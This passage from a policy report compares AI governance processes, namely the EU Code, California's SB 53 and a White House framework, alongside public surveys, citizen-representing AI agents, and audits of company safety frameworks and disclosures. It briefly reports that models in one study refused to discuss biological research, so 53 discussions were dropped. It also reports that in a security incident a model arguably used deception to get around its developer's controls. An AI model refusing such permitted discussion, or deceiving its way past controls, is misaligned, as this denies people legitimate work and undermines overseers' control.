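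The size of this advantage depends on which models the framework covers. If it applies only to the handful that are best at hacking, most small developers will never need it, and nearly all the affected companies may have seen the preview. If it covers more models, officials have given some competitors a head start. The public can't tell which is true without seeing the text. It also can't tell whether the companies asked for changes during the preview or got them.

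### The three cases compared

| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Nearly 1,000 attendees and published drafts, with separate workshops for providers | Public comments on the expert report; public debate on the bill | Preview for selected companies |
| Who held the pen | 13 independent experts | Academics for the report, Wiener for the bill | The administration |
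| Time taken | Nine months, about ten weeks past the deadline | One year from veto to signature | Two months |
| Strictness | Detailed duties, with the AI Act's fines behind them | Duties to publish and report, with fines up to $1 million | Voluntary, with unpublished terms |
| Acceptance | 21 companies signed all of it, xAI one chapter, Meta nothing | Binding on all covered developers; backed by Anthropic | Not publicly known; over 25 organisations want the text released |

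The White House process was the most secretive and also the fastest, but its framework was a voluntary procedure that needed no vote. California had to get SB 53 through two legislative chambers and past a governor who had vetoed an earlier bill. SB 53 would probably have taken longer even with no outside participants, so the difference in speed is weak evidence that participation slows rule-making.

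The strictness of the rules doesn't closely match the openness of the process either. The EU's process was the most open of the three and produced the most detailed text, but the AI Act already required providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The thirteen experts were working out how companies should meet that duty. California's working group had no such law to build on and was advising a governor who had just rejected a strict bill.

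Politics also changed during the drafting. Between the second and third drafts of the EU's Code, the Commission promised that the Code would add no extra burden for companies, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned European leaders at a summit in Paris that their rules could kill the technology. Soon afterwards, the drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list. The provider workshops might explain the removal, but so might pressure from Washington, the Commission's new priorities or the drafters' own judgment. All of these pushed in the same direction at about the same time.

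The cases also influenced one another. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, most of the large American developers had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's Code, so a California law that asked for similar documents was easier for them to comply with than it would have been a year earlier. Some of the same people worked on the Code and the California report. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code and a lead writer of the report, and Anka Reuel was another vice-chair and a member of the report's writing group. Bengio and a third vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, reviewed a draft of the report. Where the Code and the report overlap, such as on protecting whistleblowers, many participants may have independently wanted the same thing, or a few experts may have carried the idea from one to the other.

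To isolate the effect of participation, a researcher would need to know what the same drafters would have written at the same time, under the same law, with fewer participants. Comparing the three cases can't show this, because they differ in drafters, timing and law. Comparisons within a single case are more informative, because much of the background stays the same. For example, manipulation and discrimination were on the same EU list, with the same drafters and deadline, and only discrimination was removed. That comparison is possible because the EU published its drafts. Nobody outside the White House and the companies it chose can make a similar comparison for the federal framework.

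## Surveys and experiments with the public

Most of the people affected by the EU's Code, California's law or the White House framework had no part in writing them. Researchers have tried to find out what these people want by running surveys, asking them to write principles and, most recently, giving them AI agents to argue on their behalf. Surveys can also help explain why the public and AI experts disagree. The two groups may know different things, want different things, or stand to gain and lose different amounts.

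### The same questions for the public and for experts

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in the second half of 2024. The table shortens the wording slightly.

| Question | Answer | Public | Experts |
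|---|---|---|---|
| What impact will AI have on the US over the next 20 years? | Very or somewhat positive | 17% | 56% |
| Is the increased use of AI more likely to harm you or benefit you? | Benefit | 24% | 76% |
| Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | Fewer | 64% | 39% |
| Are you more concerned that the US government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | Not far enough | 58% | 56% |
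| How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | Not too much or none | 62% | 53% |
| How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | Not too much or none | 59% | 55% |

Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but almost exactly as likely to worry that regulation would be too weak. People can therefore want more oversight of a technology they expect to benefit from. The question about regulation is less useful for predicting support for a particular law, because respondents said which of two mistakes worried them more. Someone who fears weak regulation may still oppose a licensing system or an expensive yearly audit.

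Pew invited experts who had spoken at or published in 21 AI conferences, so the sample does not represent everyone who works on AI. According to the full report from the Pew Research Center (2025), 12 percent of those invited responded. Two thirds of the respondents worked at a college or university and 21 percent at a private company. Three quarters were men, and 63 percent of the men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of the women. If half the sample had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent. That is still far above the public's 17 percent, so the shortage of women explains only a little of the gap.

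The public has not become more enthusiastic since then. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent thought too slowly.

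The apparent drop in the share of the public who expect AI to harm them is probably due to a change in the question. In 2024, 43 percent thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them. In 2026, only 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves, but this time people could also answer "equally positive and negative", and 27 percent did.

### Disagreements about facts, values and interests

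A good test could settle a disagreement about whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen. But more testing won't help when people agree on the risk and disagree about whether to accept it in exchange for faster medical research. A regulator that knows which kind of disagreement it faces can decide whether to commission more research or start negotiating.

Survey answers are hard to interpret when the questions use vague terms. Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years, and 35 percent of the public but only 20 percent of experts thought this was extremely or very likely. The difference suggests that experts see less danger, although "major harm" is a vague term.

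The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a more precise question and found the opposite. Experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public.

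The two surveys sampled different people almost two years apart, and AI improved a great deal in between. But the wording probably also matters. Someone who thinks of mass unemployment or the decline of friendship as "major harm to humans" can be very worried about AI without expecting it to cause a single large disaster. An official who read only Pew's question might conclude that experts needed to reassure the public about catastrophes, when the public may have other harms in mind.

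Survey results also depend on who takes part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years, close to Pew's figure for experts, but 42 percent of the public did too, far more than Pew found among the public. Most of the institute's public panel had already taken part in similar research, and they may be more interested in technology than most people, even after statistical adjustment.

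Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to separate beliefs about facts from preferences. They asked people how fast AI would progress by 2030, and then what would happen to the US economy if progress were slow, moderate or rapid. People also estimated how six policies would affect growth and employment, and said whether they supported each one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), which helped run the survey, the participants were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

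The groups made similar economic forecasts. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, and forecasts varied more within groups than between them. But the groups supported different policies. Among economists, 72 percent supported retraining workers, 37 percent supported a universal basic income, and 14 percent supported a government job guarantee. The public supported both the targeted policies and the broad ones.

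Since the forecasts were so close, different expectations about AI can't explain much of this gap. It may reflect a difference in values, with the public caring more about security and economists more about efficiency. It may also reflect a factual disagreement about what a job guarantee would do, such as whether it would draw people away from more productive work.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, rather than because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. This limits what disclosure by companies could achieve. A frontier developer has private knowledge of what its models can do, and sharing it would help forecasters estimate the pace of progress. It would help much less with the main source of disagreement, because the developer doesn't know how the economy will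 respond either.

Some disagreement comes from people's own interests. Three quarters of Pew's experts expected to benefit personally from AI. A researcher who expects a better job and a cashier who expects to lose hers could agree on every forecast for the country, share the same ideals and still want different rules. Fifty-six percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25 percent of experts. But experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, by 62 percent to 33 percent. If the experts are right, many drivers who ought to take part in the debate about AI may not realise that it concerns them.

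### Whether trust follows the record

Experts who work for companies trust companies more than experts at universities do. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the first Pew report, McClain and colleagues found that 60 percent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of private-sector experts. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the private-sector experts do not seem to be more trusting in general.

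They may trust companies because they have seen careful safety work that outsiders can't see, or because companies pay their salaries. A survey of insiders can't distinguish between these explanations. But most of them probably don't work for a frontier developer, so they may know little more than a professor does about how OpenAI or Anthropic tests its models.

Changes over time give a better idea of what affects trust. Pew asked the public the same two questions about confidence before and after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

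| Little or no confidence in | Group | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| | All adults | 59% | 59% |

Republicans had become more likely than Democrats to trust the government on AI. The Next Web (2026) cites another Pew survey, from March 2025, in which 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. Trump had been in office for about two months, so many people seem to have changed their minds before the new administration had much of a record on AI.

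Overall confidence in companies looks stable because Republicans became more confident and Democrats less so, by about the same amount. Both were judging the same companies, so a change in safety work is unlikely to explain both shifts. Some people may have reacted to the companies' closer relations with the Trump administration, which are reasonable to consider but are weak evidence of whether a model is safe.

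Trust that shifts with elections is a problem for the theory of conditional trust, in which users base their trust in a regulator on its record. A regulator has little to gain from doing its job well if it loses half the country's confidence after one election and regains it after the next. Conditional trust may work better among hospitals, banks and insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a product and can afford to study the evidence.

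Low public confidence in an AI company may be reasonable, because people who have seen no reliable evidence about how the company tests its models have no particular reason to trust it.

These surveys can't show whether disclosure, an independent audit or government approval would raise trust, because Pew didn't show people any of these before asking the questions. Researchers could test the effect of an audit, for example, by describing a careful developer to half the participants and a careless one to the rest, and then showing some people in each half an auditor's report. If trust rose for both developers, people would be responding to the mere presence of an auditor. The report would help people to trust correctly only if it raised trust in the careful developer and lowered trust in the careless one. If researchers described only one developer and found that an audit raised trust in it,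 they couldn't tell which of these had happened.

### Asking the public to write principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could write the options themselves, whereas survey respondents choose among options that someone else wrote.

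Anthropic trains its models partly on a *constitution*, a written list of principles. The model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model also uses them to judge which of two answers is better. The company's staff wrote most of the original list, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

A survey company recruited participants to resemble the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. They used the online platform Polis to contribute 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes to agree with, disagree with or pass on other people's statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern, and the organisers kept the statements that had strong support in both. This excluded divisive statements, such as one that placed the common good above individual rights and another that placed individual liberty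 above collective welfare.

The organisers estimated that the public's constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's own. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) then trained one model on each text. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's text showed less bias across nine social categories, including disability.

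The experiment is good evidence that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less useful. It is weaker evidence that the public gained any power, because the organisers edited and merged statements to make them suitable for training, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

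Participants also wrote rules for the chatbot, not the company. They didn't decide which tests a model must pass before release or who should check the results, questions that governments and developers argue about. Because the method keeps only what both groups already accept, it is good at finding common ground but can't resolve disputes over rules with clear winners and losers.

A *citizens' assembly* goes further towards resolving such conflicts. Organisers choose members by lot, arrange for experts to brief them, and ask them to discuss the issue and agree on recommendations. This gives people time to learn and change their minds. But an assembly has room for very few people, and its members may need days of briefing before they can discuss a subject as technical as the safety testing of frontier models.

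### AI agents that speak for people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to include many more people. An AI agent interviews a person and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. All eight researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind, one of the companies that such a process might help to govern.

In a short interview, the agent describes a topic, such as AI and biological research, and four priorities that could share a budget. It asks how the person would divide the money, follows up with two more questions and promises to do its best. It also has the person's answers to a brief survey. The agents then discuss the budget under aliases, each sending one message a round so that none can speak more often than another. After each round, a separate AI agent called the Policy Writer revises a draft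 budget in response to their messages.

Anthis and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people with life stories written by a language model. In 1,000 discussions, these simulated people drafted general rules for *AI swarms*, large groups of AI agents working together. The simulated people always agreed at the earliest possible round, and 916 of the final texts required human approval for some kinds of action. Real negotiators also find it easy to agree on principles that leave the details open. Anthis and colleagues then changed the task to dividing a budget, because one priority can gain only if another loses, and disagreements emerged.

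They measured an agent's influence by comparing the group's final budget with the one the agent's simulated person wanted. Suppose the person wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 percent for each. The person would move 20 percent of the money, so the two budgets are 80 percent similar.

In 6,000 discussions that used only Google's Gemini models, the final budget was on average 75.0 percent similar to the one a represented person wanted. Budgets from groups without an agent for that person were 68.8 percent similar, so being represented in a group of five moved the result about 6 percentage points closer to what the person wanted.

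Some of this influence was unrelated to the person's views. Each extra 10 words in an agent's messages added 0.36 points of similarity, so an agent told to write 100 words would gain about 3.4 points over one told to write 5. That is more than half the average benefit of being represented at all. Agents also gained influence by being less cooperative, stating their person's preferences as numbers, and speaking later in the round.

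In a separate experiment with models from several companies, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. If people had to bring their own agents, people with a better model or better instructions would get more of what they wanted. Anthis and colleagues also had to drop 53 of these discussions because models refused to talk about biological research, so the companies that train the models can affect which policies agents representing the public can discuss.

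### What people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 people through an online research platform, with quotas to match the US population in age, gender, race and political affiliation. Participants tried three processes in random order and rated their satisfaction with each.

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
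| Representation by an agent | Gave an interview, after which the agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

The paper's headline result is that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire that people completed after each process. Agents closed only about half of the gap on the ratings in the table, and about 40 percent on ratings that people gave during the processes. On fairness, agents closed 82 percent of the gap, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

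In the study by Anthis and colleagues, the participant was the only human in the group even during direct discussion. When asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, participants split about evenly, but none of them had tried such a discussion in the study.

Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves. This is encouraging, although people may not notice which of their arguments an agent left out. A stricter test would compare participants' votes on new proposals with their agents' votes.

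A more basic objection is that being simulated is not the same as taking part, and the experiment gives it some support. Participants were more satisfied with direct discussion, and how accurate they thought their agents were explained virtually none of the difference. This suggests that they did not prefer direct discussion only because agents misrepresented them. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

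People also learn from taking part. On average, participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and by 13.9 after an agent had represented them. An agent that faithfully defends a person's earlier view may therefore be defending one that the person would have given up during the discussion. The organisers could reduce this problem by showing people the discussion and letting them change their agents' instructions before the final round.

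The ratings also show that people can trust a process more than it deserves. Participants found representation by agents nearly as fair as speaking for themselves, but they could not see that longer messages or a different model could shift the result. Still, 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system. Limiting message length and using the same model for all the agents would remove some of the unfairness.

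Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss private information that companies and governments can't share with the public, which would be a new way to deal with information asymmetry. Citizens' agents could perhaps read a frontier developer's confidential test results and report only a recommendation. The experiment didn't test this. It would require a great deal of trust, because citizens would have to accept a recommendation without seeing the reasons, from an agent that probably runs on a model made by one of the companies under discussion. Someone independent of those companies would at least have to run the agents and check how they had used the information.

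### What companies use consultation for

Companies can consult people without any new technology, and many organisations urge them to. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared this advice with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, and left out anything written by companies. They then surveyed 130 people who worked on AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

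Twenty-six of the 29 organisations recommended consultation as a way to shift decision-making power towards the people a system affects. Twenty-two wanted it to help developers anticipate risks, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to let outsiders monitor the system.

When the AI workers said why they involved stakeholders in a particular system, 58 percent chose understanding stakeholders' needs and 48 percent chose making the system easier to use. Only 14 percent chose increasing public trust, and 11 percent chose giving agency to the people affected. One interviewee said their management cared only about whether customers would buy the product.

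The companies' choice of whom to consult fits these motives. Thirty-two percent of the AI workers said their system affected people who didn't use it, but only 11 percent had involved such people. Twenty-eight percent said their system affected the general public, and 4 percent had involved the public. Companies were no more likely to consult a group when they expected the system to affect it.

Timing also limited what outsiders could change. Companies mostly brought them in to try a prototype or test how easy the product was to use, after its purpose was settled. None of the ten interviewees described a case where users or other affected people had helped decide what a system was for. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said that management would do "a bit" if bad press threatened the company's numbers.

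The sample was not representative. Kallina and colleagues recruited most participants through a paid research platform, and few are likely to work on frontier models. The participants had volunteered to talk about consultation, so they probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues did. Yet even they had little success in persuading their managers.

A company can truthfully say that it has consulted its stakeholders when it has spoken only to its customers. Officials who hear this claim should ask who took part, at what stage, and what the company changed as a result. Asking customers what they want is still reasonable, and a hospital that tests a diagnostic tool before buying it may well catch dangerous errors.

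Only 28 percent of the AI workers in the study chose legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. A law requiring companies to consult people who don't use a product, before deciding what the product is for, would therefore probably achieve more than another guidance document. Companies might still do the minimum, so the law would also have to require them to publish what people told them and how they responded.

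## Audits of company disclosures and promises

A disclosure law does little good if companies can comply with vague or false statements. Since 2023, researchers have been scoring AI developers' disclosures and checking them against the developers' promises. Most of these audits rely on public documents, so they measure what a company has put in writing and only indirectly how it behaves.

### Scores for openness

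The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for companies that make general-purpose AI models, is one of the few audits that researchers have repeated. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team writes 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about what a company has made public, and gives one point for each "yes". The indicators cover how the company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Points are for disclosure, not good conduct, so a company that publishes how much energy it used for training earns that point however high the figure is.

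| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, often with new information |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the team searched for the rest |

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, but in 2024 the team asked companies to report on themselves. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the 21-point rise. Some of the gains were modest. Several companies, for example, earned points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data.

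The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team rewrote the indicators. It added questions, such as whether a company reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the team also made several indicators harder to meet. The newly assessed companies included xAI, which scored only 14.

Newcomers can't explain the whole drop, since six companies in both editions lost an average of 15.5 points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost 6 or fewer. But harder questions could explain much of the drop. The evidence of a real decline is stronger where a company stopped answering the same question. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. The Index is therefore more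 reliable for comparing companies within one year than for tracking the industry over time. A 2026 edition does not seem to be out yet.

The 2025 edition scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five ranked in the middle, far below IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs and above Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one. This is plausible, but a guess based on five scores. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may simply ask for more documentation than consumers do. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although IBM has fewer secrets to protect than a company with one of the most capable models.

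### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

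At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve that had appeared. Six other companies had promised a framework but not published one. The study used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for phrases like "may consider" than for firm promises.

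| | White House commitments | Seoul frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Public evidence that a company did what it promised | How much a framework commits the company to |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Typical score | Average of 53% | Median of 18% |
| Highest and lowest | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Best area | Marking AI-generated images and audio, 92% | Reducing risks, median of 21% |
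| Worst area | Security of model weights, 17% | Identifying risks, median of 16% |

The two typical scores aren't comparable. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks against what a nuclear operator would be expected to promise, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still score 18 percent.

The 92 percent for marking AI-generated content is flattering, since many companies got full marks for making no images or audio at all. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84 percent. The low score for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) has the opposite problem. Eleven companies scored zero, but none of the 16 had promised to publish its security practices, so some may have good security that they keep quiet about. Still, for each indicator in this area at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others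 could probably say more without helping attackers. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

Every company's Seoul framework scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Almost none described how to look for kinds of risk that nobody had listed yet. But a framework that combined the best existing answer on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, which had helped the third-placed company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. They disclose this, and they published their reasons for every score.

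A company's rank depends heavily on the questions used to score it. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments but second to last in the 2025 Transparency Index among the six companies included in every edition. A good score that a company cites may come from questions that have little to do with the risk at hand.

### Changes that companies don't announce

Both of these audits are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have since rewritten many of their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed.

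The eight revisions that came with such an account made 392 changes to what the commitments required. For 30 percent of these changes, the account didn't mention the subject. For another 34 percent, it mentioned the general area but not the specific change. For example, Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, such as by a factor of two. The new version dropped the number, but the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its thresholds. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

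About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu also counted 173 new commitments. With these included, changes that added or strengthened commitments slightly outnumber the rest, by about 250 to 230. These counts can't show whether the additions matter as much as the losses. Companies were less open about the weakened commitments, failing to clearly identify 70 percent of them, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones.

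Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and Anthropic's frameworks were among the documents. No human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part, but the overall pattern held when Zhu switched models.

A marked-up copy showing every edit would solve most of this problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which had 86 significant changes. Zhu proposes legally requiring companies to list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

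### SB 53's first year

Since California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any significant change within 30 days. A company can justify a revision without listing what it changed. In Zhu's data, companies didn't clearly identify 60 percent of changes before the law took effect and 67 percent afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to say that disclosure got worse, but it doesn't seem to have improved.

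According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

The public cannot yet count the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Officials may still share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the state will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

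The clearest test of the reporting rules so far was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. At a hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law probably didn't apply. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident, and three of the categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires that a model used deception to get around its developer's controls, that this happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models arguably met the first two conditions. The third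 is harder to establish because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

But officials often need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an incident reveals something unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure. They would also let companies submit some reports anonymously or in combined form, so that a company doesn't suffer for looking hard for problems.

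A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. A narrow law also helps a small office, which could easily miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. But a wider duty would add little work for companies, because a report under the current law needs little more than a date and a short summary. Officials could ask for details only when something looked serious.

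There has been little visible enforcement. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but no fine seems to have followed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Vague frameworks make violations hard to prove. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI in February of not following its own plan for a release and then calling the plan's criteria ambiguous. After the Hugging Face break-in, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's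 question about this. SB 53 gives nobody outside a company the power to decide whether a model has crossed that company's threshold.

The break-in changed some positions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

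### The logic of "trust but verify"

SB 53 follows the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check the companies' claims. Ziosi and co-authors explain that the evidence this approach produces should also help lawmakers write better rules later.

Regulating through company disclosures and promises spares officials from writing detailed rules for a technology they don't yet understand. But this approach works only if the regulator finds out whether what companies say is right, which it can't do just by collecting documents.

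So far, California relies much more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. Ziosi and co-authors say California needs to go beyond SB 53 by strengthening the organisations that evaluate AI models, making sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research and improves itself.

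*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two new California laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A report that the state published in November goes further, recommending that the state rather than companies set baseline safety standards, that independent testing be mandatory throughout a model's development, and that officials have the power to order an emergency shutdown.

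These recommendations would change both who designs the practices and who checks them. Auditors would apply a fixed standard instead of each company's own framework. The recommendations aren't law yet, and the state would still need people who can tell whether a standard suits the next generation of models.

### Training data summaries

A disclosure is useful when particular people can understand it, compare it with what other companies disclose, check whether it is true, and do something about what they find. A company can publish a training data summary that complies with a disclosure law but makes almost none of this possible.

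Since January 2026, another California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, with information in twelve categories. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary". *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) looked at the early results and found them vague. OpenAI's summary, for example, says that its data comes from public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human labelling and users.

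A novelist can't tell from OpenAI's summary of its training data whether the company trained a model on her books. A hospital choosing between two models can't use the summary to judge which was trained on more reliable medical sources, because another company could describe its data in nearly the same words. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the summary without seeing the data.

Companies also have a strong reason to be vague. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over training data. A precise summary could give other authors the evidence they need to sue, while vague summaries have had few consequences for companies so far. xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March, and the company is appealing.

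Orr argues that even a full list of contents would be insufficient, because it wouldn't explain why a company chose some data and rejected the rest. For example, the automated programs that companies use to collect web pages can favour older, English-language sites run by institutions. Knowing a company's reasons would help researchers understand such biases, but reasons are harder to check than contents, since a company can write a convincing explanation after the fact. Being able to search the contents for her name would help the novelist more than knowing the reasons.

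More specific questions would help. The 2025 Transparency Index asks for the five largest sources of each kind of data and how much the company paid to license them. Answers to these questions would be easy to compare between companies, and a dataset's owner could dispute a false one. Lawmakers could also start from what each group needs. The novelist needs a search tool, while an official worried about biological weapons needs to know whether the developer filtered out dangerous research. A single public summary would serve both poorly, and the information the official needs may be unsafe to publish.

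### Different information for different recipients

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers give each recipient only the information it can use and protect. Governments would receive the most, including descriptions of upcoming training runs. Independent experts and other developers would receive information about risks and safeguards, but not commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models. To prevent free-riding, developers would receive this information only if they also contributed their own.

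The table extends their proposal to auditors and the public.

| Recipient | What it would receive | Why it needs this |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety frameworks with every change listed, summaries of test results, and the limits on what auditors could see | To judge whether companies and regulators are doing their jobs |
| Auditors and independent experts | Full test results, records of incidents and near misses, and access to the model and staff | To find mistakes in the company's account |
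| Other developers | Newly discovered dangers and the safeguards that worked | To fix the same problem in their own models |
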